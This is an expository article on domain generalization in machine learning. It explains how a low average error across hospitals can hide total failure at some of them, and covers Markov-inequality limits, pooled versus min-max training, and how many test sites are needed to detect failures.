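# Average error and worst-domain error: how a good average can hide total failure on some domains

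## Domains, error rates and the guarantees a learner can offer

In machine learning, a predictor is a rule that assigns a label to a description of a case, such as "ill" or "healthy" to a patient's lab results. A learning algorithm, or learner, picks the rule using correctly labeled examples. People then use the rule in many places, some of which supplied no examples, and usually summarize its quality by its average error over those places. The error in the worst place can be much higher. Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning that deals with predictors for places that supplied the learner with no examples. Its theorists have defined the goal both as a low average error and as a low maximum error.

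The standard example comes from medicine. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes a research hospital A that trains an algorithm to predict whether a tumour will recur. Hospital B processes its samples differently and treats a different population, so the algorithm will typically do worse there. B could train its own algorithm, or the two could combine their records. But there will always be a hospital C that took no part, perhaps a small one far from any research centre. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) lists differences between hospitals, including the methods and chemical batches that staff use to collect specimens, and the patients' diets, environments and genes.

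The amount of accuracy a tool loses at a new site varies widely. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* reports that, in one hospital network, a model from the large main site ranked patients at the smaller sites nearly as well as at home, though its risk estimates became moderately less reliable. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a far worse case. An algorithm for diabetic eye disease caught 87% of true cases in validation. In public-health settings in northern India it caught 60–80%, and in places it correctly cleared as few as 14% of healthy people, partly because the cameras there took poorer images. Developers seldom check for such losses; of the 14 predictive studies in the scoping review *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, only one tested its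 model on data from a different location.

### Notation

A domain $D$ is a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, such as a patient's record, and $y$ is the correct label, 0 or 1. Each hospital is a domain, and two hospitals can differ in which patients they see, in how diagnoses relate to records, or both. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study the case where the same input has different correct labels in different domains, as when two groups of readers disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. If this happens often enough, no single rule that uses only $x$ can be accurate in every domain.

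The error of a predictor $h$ on a domain $D$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels a random example from it:

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

The learner chooses $h$ from a hypothesis class $H$, a set of candidate rules fixed in advance. For example, $H$ could contain every rule of the form "flag the patient if this weighted sum of lab values exceeds a cutoff".

Let $G$ be the family of domains under consideration, and let the meta-distribution $P$ be a probability distribution over $G$. In this model, data are generated by drawing a domain from $P$ and then drawing examples from that domain. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with road signs. There, $P$ is a distribution over US states, and the learner gets pictures from Florida, Wyoming and Alabama and is tested on a state it has never seen.

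The usual theory assumes that the training domains and the future ones are independent draws from the same $P$. This is a strong assumption, because hospitals that share data are rarely a random sample of hospitals. The choice of $P$ also determines how much each hospital affects the average error. A small rural hospital barely affects it if $P$ weights hospitals by their number of patients, but affects it as much as a large city hospital does if $P$ weights them equally.

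Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, also assume that $H$ contains a universal predictor, a single rule with acceptable error (they suggest 0.3) on every domain, though perhaps not the best rule on any of them. If every rule in $H$ has error of at least 0.5 on some domain, then $H$ contains no such predictor, and no training method will fix that.

### Three guarantees

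"The tool works well across hospitals" can mean at least three things. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the average error. The threshold $\tau$ is the highest acceptable error on one domain, and $\gamma$ is a limit on the bad-domain share, which is the probability that a random domain has error above $\tau$.

| Guarantee | Formula | In terms of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Low average error | $\mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)] \le \varepsilon$ | The expected error at a randomly drawn hospital is at most $\varepsilon$ |
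| Low error on almost every domain | $\Pr_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h) > \tau] \le \gamma$ | At most a share $\gamma$ of hospitals has an error above $\tau$ |
| Low error on every domain | $\max_{D\in G}\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \tau$ | No hospital has an error above $\tau$ |

The average guarantee came first historically, according to *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022). It sets no limit on the error at any single hospital, so a very good result at one can offset a very bad result at another. The guarantee for almost every domain limits how many hospitals may fail, but not how badly they do. A bound on the maximum error is the strongest of the three guarantees, because if no domain has error above $\tau$, the bad-domain share is zero and the average is at most $\tau$.

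A guarantee on worst-domain error is also the hardest to offer. A learner sees only finitely many domains, and Eastwood and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot minimize the maximum error over all possible domains without restrictions on how the domains may differ. If the hospitals in the training data are all alike and the next one is very different, there is little reason to expect the learner to do well there.

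Setting $\gamma = 0$ almost turns the second guarantee into the third. The difference is that a probability under $P$ is unaffected by domains with probability zero, while a maximum over $G$ includes them. The two guarantees agree for a finite list of hospitals if each has some chance of being drawn, but they can differ if $G$ contains a hospital with probability zero under $P$.

Each of these guarantees holds only with some probability, because the training data are a random draw and the draw may be unlucky. Theorists write $\delta$ for the probability of an unlucky draw. A full statement of the second guarantee therefore contains two probabilities: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, at most a share $\gamma$ of domains has error above $\tau$. The two are easy to confuse, but lowering $\delta$ only makes the guarantee more likely to hold. It does not reduce the share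 $\gamma$ of hospitals that may have error above $\tau$.

### The average is the error on one merged domain

Let $\bar{D}$ be the mixture of all domains: to sample from it, draw a hospital from $P$, draw a patient from that hospital, and throw away the hospital's name. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)] = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y]\Big]$$

$$= \Pr_{(x,y)\sim \bar{D}}[h(x)\neq y] = \mathrm{err}_{\bar{D}}(h).$$

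The first line is the definition of error. The second follows because averaging a probability over a random choice of hospital gives the overall probability. Garg and colleagues describe the average performance across domains as the error rate on a random example from a random domain. Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that, for a predictor that uses only $x$, the domain drops out of the calculation, leaving an "average" domain.

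An average guarantee does not account for which domains the errors come from. Suppose ten hospitals each send 100 patients and the tool makes 100 mistakes in all. It might make ten mistakes at each hospital, or it might be wrong about every patient from one hospital and right about all the others. The error on the merged set is 0.1 in both cases, and we could not distinguish them with any amount of further data from $\bar{D}$ unless it included hospital names.

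Merging the hospitals into a single mixture does not work for the other two guarantees, because both require each hospital's error separately, to compare it with $\tau$ or with the other hospitals' errors. Giving the predictor a hint about the hospital, such as a description of it, may well lower the error, but one can treat the hint as part of $x$, so the average is still the error on a single mixture.

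### PAC learning and VC dimension

Since $\bar{D}$ is a single distribution, the classical theory of learning from one distribution applies to it. Garg and colleagues observe that a learner can take just the first example from each training domain. Those examples are independent draws from $\bar{D}$, so any ordinary guarantee covers the average error.

The classical theory is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A class $H$ is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough examples, outputs a predictor with error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This must hold for every choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and for every distribution on which some rule in $H$ makes no errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for instance, at least 99 of 100 runs on fresh training data must produce a rule that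 misdiagnoses at most 5% of new patients. Real data seldom allow a perfect rule, so a version called agnostic learning requires only an error within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any rule in $H$ achieves.

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible $H$ is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in $H$ can label in every possible way. The class of rules "flag everyone whose blood value is above a cutoff" has VC dimension 1, because a cutoff can flag or not flag any one patient but can never flag the lower of two values without also flagging the higher. For a class of VC dimension $d$, agnostic learning takes on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so halving the tolerated excess error quadruples the number needed. A class with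 infinite VC dimension is not learnable in this sense.

A PAC guarantee applies only to new examples from the distribution that produced the training examples. If a tool was trained on patients from Hospital A, the guarantee covers future patients of Hospital A but not patients of Hospital C.

### Pooled training and min-max training

Given data from $n$ training domains $D_1, \dots, D_n$, the learner can measure each rule's error on each domain's sample. Call the measured error $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{D_i}(h)$. Two simple ways of choosing a rule are

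$$\hat{h}_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{D_i}(h), \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{minmax}} = \arg\min_{h\in H}\ \max_{1\le i\le n}\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{D_i}(h).$$

The left-hand formula is pooled training, also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). A developer merges the records of several hospitals into one file and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes in it. The right-hand formula is min-max training, in which the developer counts mistakes separately for each hospital and picks the rule with the lowest error rate at its worst hospital. The pooled formula gives each hospital equal weight, which matches a merged file only if all the samples are the same size. If one hospital contributes 9,000 records and another 1,000, the merged file gives the larger one nine times the weight. Min-max training requires knowing which hospital each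 record came from, and merged data sets do not always keep that information.

A toy example from Dwork and colleagues' 2025 paper shows how pooled and min-max training can choose different rules. $H$ contains two rules. One has error 0.3 on every domain. The other has error 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.25. Given enough data, pooled training chooses the second rule. Min-max training chooses the first, as long as the training data includes at least one domain where the second rule has error 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the bad-domain share is zero for the min-max choice and one half for the pooled choice. Yet the pooled choice makes fewer mistakes overall, and someone who cared only about the total number of misdiagnoses would be right to prefer it.

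### Total failure and chance-level failure

On its bad domains the second rule has error 0.5. With two equally common labels, this is chance-level failure, because a coin toss would do as well. Total failure means error 1, a wrong answer on every case. This could happen if one hospital recorded malignant tumours as 1 and another recorded them as 0. If a rule is always wrong about a yes-or-no question, reversing its answers makes it always right. Reversal doesn't help a rule at chance level, because its error would still be 0.5.

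An average error of 0.25 can hide total failure on a quarter of the domains, as Dwork and colleagues note in the same paper, or chance-level failure on half of them.

The baseline of 0.5 also depends on having two equally common labels. If 10% of a hospital's patients are ill, a rule that labels everyone healthy has an error of 0.1 without using any patient records. A tool with an error of 0.3 at that hospital would meet a threshold of 0.3 but make three times as many mistakes as that rule. With ten equally common labels, guessing gives an error of 0.9, so an error of 0.5 would be much better than guessing.

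### Domains seen and examples seen

A learner has data from $n$ domains, with $m$ examples from each. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the task as generalization on two levels, from seen to unseen examples within a domain and from seen to unseen domains. They criticize earlier error bounds for not cleanly separating the two.

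More examples from one hospital give a more precise estimate of a rule's error there, but almost no information about its error at another hospital. If a fixed rule fails at 5% of hospitals, the chance that ten randomly drawn hospitals include none of the failing ones is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, whether each hospital supplies a hundred records or a million. Reducing that chance to below 5% requires at least 59 hospitals.

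The same split appears in a theorem by Eastwood and colleagues about estimating the error level that a predictor stays under on a given share of domains. Their estimate can be off in the error level, an inaccuracy that vanishes as $m$ grows, or in the share of domains, which is corrected only as $n$ grows. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) isolates the second problem by letting the number of examples per domain go to infinity, so any remaining difficulty must come from having too few domains. In the 2025 paper, Dwork and colleagues call the number of domains a learner needs the domain sample complexity, to distinguish it from the ordinary count of examples.

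*Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), discusses a bound on how far the measured average error can be from the true one. The bound generally gets worse if $n$ domains of $m$ examples are replaced with a single pooled set of $nm$. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual errors need not follow the same pattern. But the result fits the arithmetic above, since a thousand records from each of 59 hospitals offer a fair chance of including one where the model does badly, while 59,000 records from one hospital do not.

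## How much failure a given average error allows

In Dwork and colleagues' example of total failure, a diagnostic tool with an average error of 0.25 is right about every patient at three quarters of hospitals and wrong about every patient at the rest. A tool that misdiagnoses a quarter of the patients at each hospital has the same average error. With an error threshold of 0.3, the second tool is acceptable at every hospital, while the first is unacceptable at a quarter of them.

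An average error of 0.25 allows even more bad hospitals than that. A hospital misses the threshold even if its error is only slightly above 0.3, so the same number of mistakes can make more hospitals miss it if each has fewer of them. If ten hospitals have equal weight, an average of 0.25 means their errors add up to 2.5. Eight hospitals with error 0.3125 and two with error 0 give that total, and all eight miss the threshold. Nine bad hospitals are impossible, because nine errors above 0.3 add up to more than 2.7.

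### The largest possible share of bad domains

The general version of this argument is Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability. Write $s$ for the bad-domain share. The bad domains contribute at least $s\tau$ to the average. The other domains contribute at least zero, because an error rate cannot be negative. If the average is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)] \;\ge\; s\cdot\tau + (1-s)\cdot 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

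With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.3$, the limit is five sixths, or about 83% of domains. A tool can get arbitrarily close to this limit but can't reach it, because a bad domain's error must be strictly above 0.3. For example, an error of 0.301 on 83% of domains and 0 on the rest gives an average just under 0.25. If the average is at or above the threshold, the ratio is at least 1, so the inequality allows every domain to be bad.

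The table gives the limits for several averages. Its last two columns give the limits, found by the same argument, for errors at chance level (0.5) or above and for total failure.

| Average error | Limit on the share with error above 0.3 | Limit on the share with error of 0.5 or more | Limit on the share with error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83.3% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 33.3% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 16.7% | 10% | 5% |
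| 0.03 | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.003 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The limits in a row are alternatives. A tool with an average error of 0.10 can fail totally on 10% of domains only if it is perfect on all the others.

Markov's inequality holds for any tool and any set of domains, so it gives a worst-case limit. Many real tools will have far fewer bad domains than the table allows. But someone who knows only that the average is 0.25 cannot tell where between zero and 83% the share of bad domains lies.

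Knowing how much the error varies between domains would narrow the range. The standard deviation is 0 for the uniform tool and 0.43 for the all-or-nothing tool, though both have the same average. If a tool has an average error of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.03, its error can exceed 0.3 on at most about 8% of domains, by Cantelli's inequality, a relative of Markov's. Markov's inequality alone gives a limit of 67%. But a developer needs separate error rates for a number of hospitals to estimate the standard deviation, and could use those rates to count the bad hospitals directly.

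### From the bad-domain share back to the average

A limit on the bad-domain share also limits the average. If at most a share $\gamma$ of domains has error above $\tau$, the worst case is an error of 1 on all of those and exactly $\tau$ on all the others:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)] \le (1-\gamma)\,\tau + \gamma.$$

For $\tau = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this is $0.297 + 0.01 = 0.307$. So a developer who can promise an error of at most 0.3 at 99% of hospitals can also promise an average of at most 0.307, even if the tool fails completely at the other 1%. The average can exceed the threshold $\tau$ by at most $\gamma(1-\tau)$, which is small when $\gamma$ is small. With the same $\tau$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the limit on the average rises to 0.44.

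In this example, the share guarantee limits the average error to 0.307, only 0.007 above the 0.3 threshold, whereas an average of 0.307 puts no limit on the share of domains with error above 0.3. The share guarantee is still not better in every respect, because an average of 0.307 may be much higher than the best average available. A hospital network that wants as few total misdiagnoses as possible would therefore learn little from the guarantee.

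### When an average guarantee is enough

An average guarantee implies the guarantee for almost every domain if $\varepsilon/\tau \le \gamma$, or equivalently

$$\varepsilon \le \gamma\tau.$$

To guarantee that at most a share $\gamma = 0.01$ of domains have an error above the threshold $\tau = 0.3$, the average error must be at most $\gamma\tau = 0.003$. Someone who would accept 300 mistakes per 1,000 patients at any one hospital must therefore require an average of at most 3 per 1,000. Without further assumptions, the limit cannot be higher, because for any average above $\gamma\tau$, some arrangement of errors puts more than a share $\gamma$ of domains above the threshold.

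Garg and colleagues use the same arithmetic in a proof about learning decision trees, but apply it to random draws of training data rather than random domains. They want an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and note that an expected error of at most $\varepsilon\delta$ is enough. They can reach that target because they assume that some tree labels every example correctly, so their upper bound on the expected error shrinks toward zero as the learner gets more training domains and more examples from each. Aiming for $\varepsilon\delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$ multiplies both numbers by $1/\delta$, so for $\delta = 0.01$ their proof requires a hundred times as many domains and a hundred times as many examples per domain.

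More data does not help if the labels are unreliable. Suppose that at every hospital, each recorded diagnosis has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, regardless of the patient. Even a rule that always gives the true diagnosis will then disagree with the records 20% of the time, and no rule can do better. The lowest possible average error is 0.2, which is 67 times the required 0.003. Yet this rule's error is 0.2 at every hospital, which is within the threshold of 0.3. A rule can therefore succeed on every domain even when no rule can reach the average error that would guarantee success on almost all of them.

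In this case a developer who knew about the noise could do better than Markov's inequality. If the error cannot be below some floor $b$ on any domain, the same argument applied to the excess over $b$ gives

$$s \le \frac{\varepsilon - b}{\tau - b}.$$

With a floor of 0.2, an average of 0.21 allows at most 10% of domains to exceed 0.3, and an average of 0.201 allows at most 1%. These limits assume that the floor holds at every hospital. If some hospitals keep cleaner records, a tool's errors there can be well below 0.2 and again offset high errors elsewhere.

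Dwork and colleagues assume only a universal predictor, not a floor. They define $\tau^*$ as the smallest threshold that some rule in $H$ meets on every domain drawn from $P$. When $\tau^*$ is 0.2, a tiny average error may still be possible, because the error of 0.2 might occur only at a rare kind of hospital. A tiny average is impossible when errors near 0.2 are unavoidable at ordinary hospitals, as with the noisy records.

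The size of $\tau^*$ also determines how much harm pooled training can do. The rule that meets the threshold $\tau^*$ on every domain has an average error of at most $\tau^*$. With unlimited data, pooled training picks the rule in $H$ with the lowest average error, so that rule's average is also at most $\tau^*$. By Markov's inequality, its error exceeds $\tau$ on at most a share $\tau^*/\tau$ of domains. For $\tau = 0.3$, this limit is 67% if $\tau^*$ is 0.2, 10% if it is 0.03 and 1% if it is 0.003. If $\tau^*$ is zero, any rule with the lowest possible average has zero error on almost every domain, and the two goals have the same solutions.

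This is why Dwork and colleagues say that the two goals can differ substantially when the threshold is not very close to zero. If some rule has an error of at most 0.001 on every domain, the pooled choice may still have an error above 0.001 on many domains, but it can be badly wrong on only very few of them.

### What pooled training will accept

Pooled training can select the bad arrangements that a given average error allows. In the earlier toy example, it selects the "split" rule, which has error 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half, over the "even" rule, which has error 0.3 on every domain.

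Pooled training can select the split rule even when the split is not half and half. If the rule had error 0.5 on a share $q$ of domains and 0 elsewhere, its average error would be $q/2$, which is below 0.3 whenever $q$ is below 0.6. Pooled training would therefore select it even if it performed at chance level at 59% of hospitals. If the rule instead had error 1 on those domains, its average would be $q$, and pooled training would still select it with total failure at up to 29% of hospitals and perfect results at the other 71%.

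Adding training hospitals makes this outcome more likely. Suppose the learner has ten equally weighted training hospitals, with enough records from each to measure both rules' errors almost exactly. The even rule has the lower measured average only if at least seven of the ten come from the split rule's bad half, which happens in 17% of draws. The split rule has the lower measured average in 62% of draws, and the two tie in the remaining 21%. With a hundred training hospitals, the split rule's measured average is lower about 97% of the time. This happens because the split rule's true average is lower and pooled training estimates the averages correctly.

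Min-max training produces the even rule unless all ten training hospitals come from the good half, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Dwork and colleagues also prove a general limit on the share of bad domains under min-max training.

The even rule is not necessarily the better choice. Moving from the split rule to the even rule lowers the number of mistakes per 1,000 patients from 500 to 300 at half the hospitals but raises it from 0 to 300 at the other half, where doctors would have good reason to object.

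### Large domains and small ones

All these calculations assume that the bad-domain share and the average use the same weights, but often they do not. The average may weight hospitals by number of patients, while someone asking how many hospitals a tool fails at probably wants each hospital to count once.

Imagine ten large hospitals with 9,900 patients each and ten small ones with 100 each. A tool has an error of 0.02 at the large hospitals and is wrong about every patient at the small ones. It makes 1,980 mistakes at the large hospitals and 1,000 at the small ones, or 2,980 among 100,000 patients. The average error per patient is just under 0.03, even though the tool fails completely at half the hospitals. If each hospital counts equally, the average error is 0.51.

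Markov's inequality still holds when hospitals are weighted by their number of patients, but it then limits the share of patients who attend bad hospitals. Even the strict condition $\varepsilon \le \gamma\tau$ does little to limit the share of hospitals that are bad. Suppose the tool makes no mistakes at the large hospitals or at one of the small ones, and 33 mistakes at each of the other nine small hospitals. That is 297 mistakes among 100,000 patients, an average below 0.003. Fewer than 1% of patients attend a hospital where the error is above 0.3, but nine of the twenty hospitals, or 45%, have an error that high.

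For a fixed list of hospitals, a limit on the weighted average error also limits the error at each hospital. If hospital $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the average is at most $\varepsilon$, its error is at most $\varepsilon/w_i$. When the weights are shares of patients and the average is 0.05, a hospital that treats half of all patients cannot have an error above 0.1, but one that treats 5% or less could have an error as high as 1. To guarantee an error below 0.3 at each of twenty equally weighted hospitals, the average would have to be below 0.015.

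Weighting every hospital equally still lets good results at some hospitals offset failures at others. It also makes a total failure that affects 9,900 people count no more than one that affects 100. A developer who reports both this average and the one weighted by number of people at least shows whether small hospitals do worse than large ones, since the two averages are the same if the tool does equally well at both.

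### How many test domains it takes to find a failure

A developer can look for bad hospitals directly by testing the tool at several of them and reporting each error. The earlier calculation for a bad-domain share of 5% works for any share $\gamma$: the probability that $n$ random hospitals include no bad one is

$$(1-\gamma)^n.$$

For $\gamma = 0.2$ and $n = 10$, this is about 11%. In the example where the tool fails completely at a quarter of hospitals, a test at four hospitals has a 32% chance of missing every bad one. The developer would then measure an average error of zero for a tool whose true average is 0.25.

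Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, treat the same problem for small trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They set the probability of seeing no events equal to a chosen level $\alpha$ and solve for the event rate. For test hospitals, this gives the largest bad-domain share that a clean result cannot exclude:

$$\gamma_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

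In an example from Carter and Woolson, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with an added treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a few cases without harm that a treatment is harmless. Similarly, if a model is tested at seven hospitals and fails at none, we can conclude with 90% confidence only that it fails at fewer than 31% of hospitals.

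| Test domains, all clean | Chance of this result if 20% are bad | Chance of this result if 5% are bad | Largest bad share not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 78% |
| 4 | 41% | 81% | 53% |
| 7 | 21% | 70% | 35% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 26% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 23% | 10% |
| 59 | under 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1% |

Here, 95% confidence means that if the share of bad domains were at or above the figure in the last column, a clean result would occur at most about 5% of the time. It takes 299 clean hospitals to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%.

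A single bad result raises the number of domains that must be tested. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army guide to reliability testing, calculates that 29 trials without a failure show at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence, but that 46 are needed if one fails. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of hospitals are bad, one bad hospital raises the number needed from 299 to 473.

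These numbers assume a very large supply of hospitals. If there are only 100 and the developer never tests the same one twice, 299 tests are neither possible nor necessary. But the developer would still have to test 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one, so checking a guarantee for every domain takes a lot of testing even when the list is short.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can tell a bad hospital from a good one. In Collins's illustration of a small sample, three successes in six attempts are compatible, at 90% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 85%. An estimate of a tool's error from six patients at one hospital would be similarly uncertain. A standard, rather cautious formula requires 738 patients to measure the error at one hospital to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For all 299 measurements to be that accurate at once,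 it requires 1,878 patients at each hospital, or more than half a million in all. The number per hospital grows only with the logarithm of the number of hospitals, as in the corresponding formula that Dwork and colleagues give for learners. Fewer patients are enough at hospitals where the error is far from the threshold.

Developers of medical AI usually report much smaller tests, if they report the number of sites at all. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Only 127 of the public summaries gave the number of test sites, with a median of four and the middle half ranging from two to seven. Even if four sites were a random sample, good results at all of them would not rule out failure at half of all hospitals.

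Testing at more than one site has become more common. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read the summaries of AI devices authorized by the FDA up to July 2025. The share of summaries that mentioned evaluation at several sites rose from about 20% to over 50%. The model's readings on this point matched those of human readers for 86% of devices in one check and 90% in another. But a summary can mention several sites and still give only one error rate for all their patients together, and that average can't show whether the device did badly at one hospital, however many were tested.

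## Theorems that bound the average error over domains

The earliest theorems on domain generalization also bound a single number, the error averaged over all domains. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) introduced the problem with an example from blood testing. A flow cytometer measures several properties of every cell in a blood sample. To diagnose leukemia, a pathologist first separates the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the other cells by drawing lines on a series of plots. A learner could automate this step by training on earlier patients' cells, which experts have labeled. Each patient is a domain, each cell is an example, and the learner gets no labels for the new patient.

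### What the first theorems assume

Blanchard and colleagues make the usual assumption that all patients, earlier and new, are independent draws from one meta-distribution. They also need the domains to be similar, in the sense that a patient's unlabeled cells give some indication of how to label them. Lymphocytes, for instance, have low values of one measurement and high values of another in every patient, though the exact levels vary. The predictor therefore takes as input both the cell to label and all of the new patient's unlabeled cells.

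Their theorem bounds the gap between the average loss measured on the training domains and the true average over the meta-distribution, for all predictors in the class at once. One part of the bound arises because the learner sees only a sample of each patient's cells, and it shrinks as the number of cells per patient grows. The other part shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training patients, and extra cells do not reduce it.

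*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with enough patients and cells, the average error approaches the lowest that any predictor of this kind can reach. The proof requires no assumptions about how the data in each domain are distributed, because it compares the learner only with that lowest average error. If the domains have nothing in common, even the lowest average error may be no better than guessing.

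If the distribution of inputs in a domain fully determines how its labels depend on the inputs, the predictor with the lowest average error also has the lowest possible error on almost every domain. It can adapt its answers to each domain, so it never has to do worse on one domain to do better on another. However, a learner with limited data only gets close to the lowest average error, and its remaining errors may all fall on a few domains.

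The 2011 paper includes a small test with 35 healthy patients, ten for training and 25 for testing. The new method mislabeled 2.29% of the test cells and pooled training mislabeled 2.32%, a difference of three cells in 10,000. Neither figure shows how the errors were spread over the 25 patients.

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) presents an algorithm that looks for a transformation of the inputs to apply before training. The transformation should make the domains' input distributions more similar while preserving the relation between inputs and labels. If one hospital's equipment reads every blood value 10% too high, a suitable rescaling would remove the difference. Their analysis shows that making the domains more similar improves expected performance on new ones. Aligning the inputs would not help when hospitals give identical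 patients different labels.

### The size of the bounds

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, give a bound for predictors that use only $x$. With $n$ training domains and $m$ examples from each, and with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every rule $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\text{average error} \le \text{measured average} + 2R_{mn} + 2R_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

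Here "error" means a loss between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the predictor's output. $R_k$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its rules can fit random labels on $k$ examples. For typical classes it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

At 95% confidence, the bound's last term alone is 0.58 with 59 training hospitals and 0.14 with a thousand. A tool may do much better than its bound, but a developer with data from a few dozen hospitals could not use this formula to promise much about even the average error.

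Li and colleagues also convert their average bound into one that holds for most domains. They start from Cantelli's inequality, which uses the standard deviation of the error across domains. The learner can't observe this standard deviation, so they replace it with an upper limit that depends only on the average error. They argue that a strategy that works well for the average should also work for the worst case, since the same amount of regularization minimizes both bounds.

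This is true of the bounds but not always of the errors. For example, the split rule has error 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the rest, so its average and standard deviation are both 0.25. The even rule has error 0.3 everywhere. With the true standard deviations, Cantelli's inequality limits the error on 95% of domains to 0.3 for the even rule and to 1.34 for the split rule, which is uninformative because an error cannot exceed 1. When the average replaces the standard deviation, the split rule gets the better bound.

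### One example from each domain

Garg and colleagues adapt the definition of PAC learning to many domains. Their learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a predictor whose average error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class. The number of domains, the number of examples per domain and the computing time may grow only polynomially.

An ordinary learner can do this using only the first example from each training domain. Each domain then counts as one example, so a hospital with a million records contributes no more than a hospital with one. For a class of VC dimension 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the usual formula for agnostic learning gives a requirement of about 4,000 hospitals, up to a constant factor.

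Garg and colleagues find this "somewhat dissatisfying", because one would hope that more examples per domain would help. They add a stricter definition, in which the number of domains may depend on $\delta$ but not on $\varepsilon$. A learner that meets it can reach any accuracy with more examples from the domains it already has.

Knowing which examples came from the same domain can also make learning much faster. In one of their settings, the share of wrong labels varies between domains but is always below one half. The learner trains a separate predictor inside each domain and uses it to relabel one fresh example from that domain. It then gives these relabeled examples to an ordinary learner. This works only because each domain has many examples with the same rate of wrong labels.

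### Learning a decision tree one leaf at a time

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf, which gives a label. When Garg and colleagues wrote, the fastest known PAC learner for trees with $s$ leaves and $n$ yes-or-no features took time $n^{O(\log s)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial. They avoid this difficulty by assuming that some unknown tree labels every example correctly and that each domain is one of its leaves, so all patients in a domain have the same diagnosis.

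The learner does not know which leaf a training domain corresponds to, and two training domains may be the same leaf. In this derivation $d$ is the number of training domains, as in the original proof, and $m$ is still the number of examples from each. The learner works as follows:

1. Keep the training domains whose patients are ill and set the others aside.
2. For each domain kept, list every condition of the form "feature $j$ has value $v$" that all $m$ patients meet.
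3. Label a new patient ill if that patient meets all the conditions on at least one list.
4. Label everyone else healthy.

Suppose a domain supplies two ill patients, both smokers without a fever, one with a cough and one without. The learner's list for that domain is "smoker, no fever".

The learner never labels a healthy patient ill. Every patient in a leaf meets the leaf's defining conditions, so the list for that leaf always includes those conditions. The list may also include other conditions that the $m$ patients happened to share, but these only make it harder to satisfy, so anyone who meets the whole list is in that leaf and is ill.

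So the learner errs only by labeling ill patients healthy, which can happen in two ways. The first is that the training data contain no domain from the patient's leaf. If $p_\ell$ is the probability that a random domain belongs to leaf $\ell$, this case adds $p_\ell(1-p_\ell)^d$ to the expected average error.

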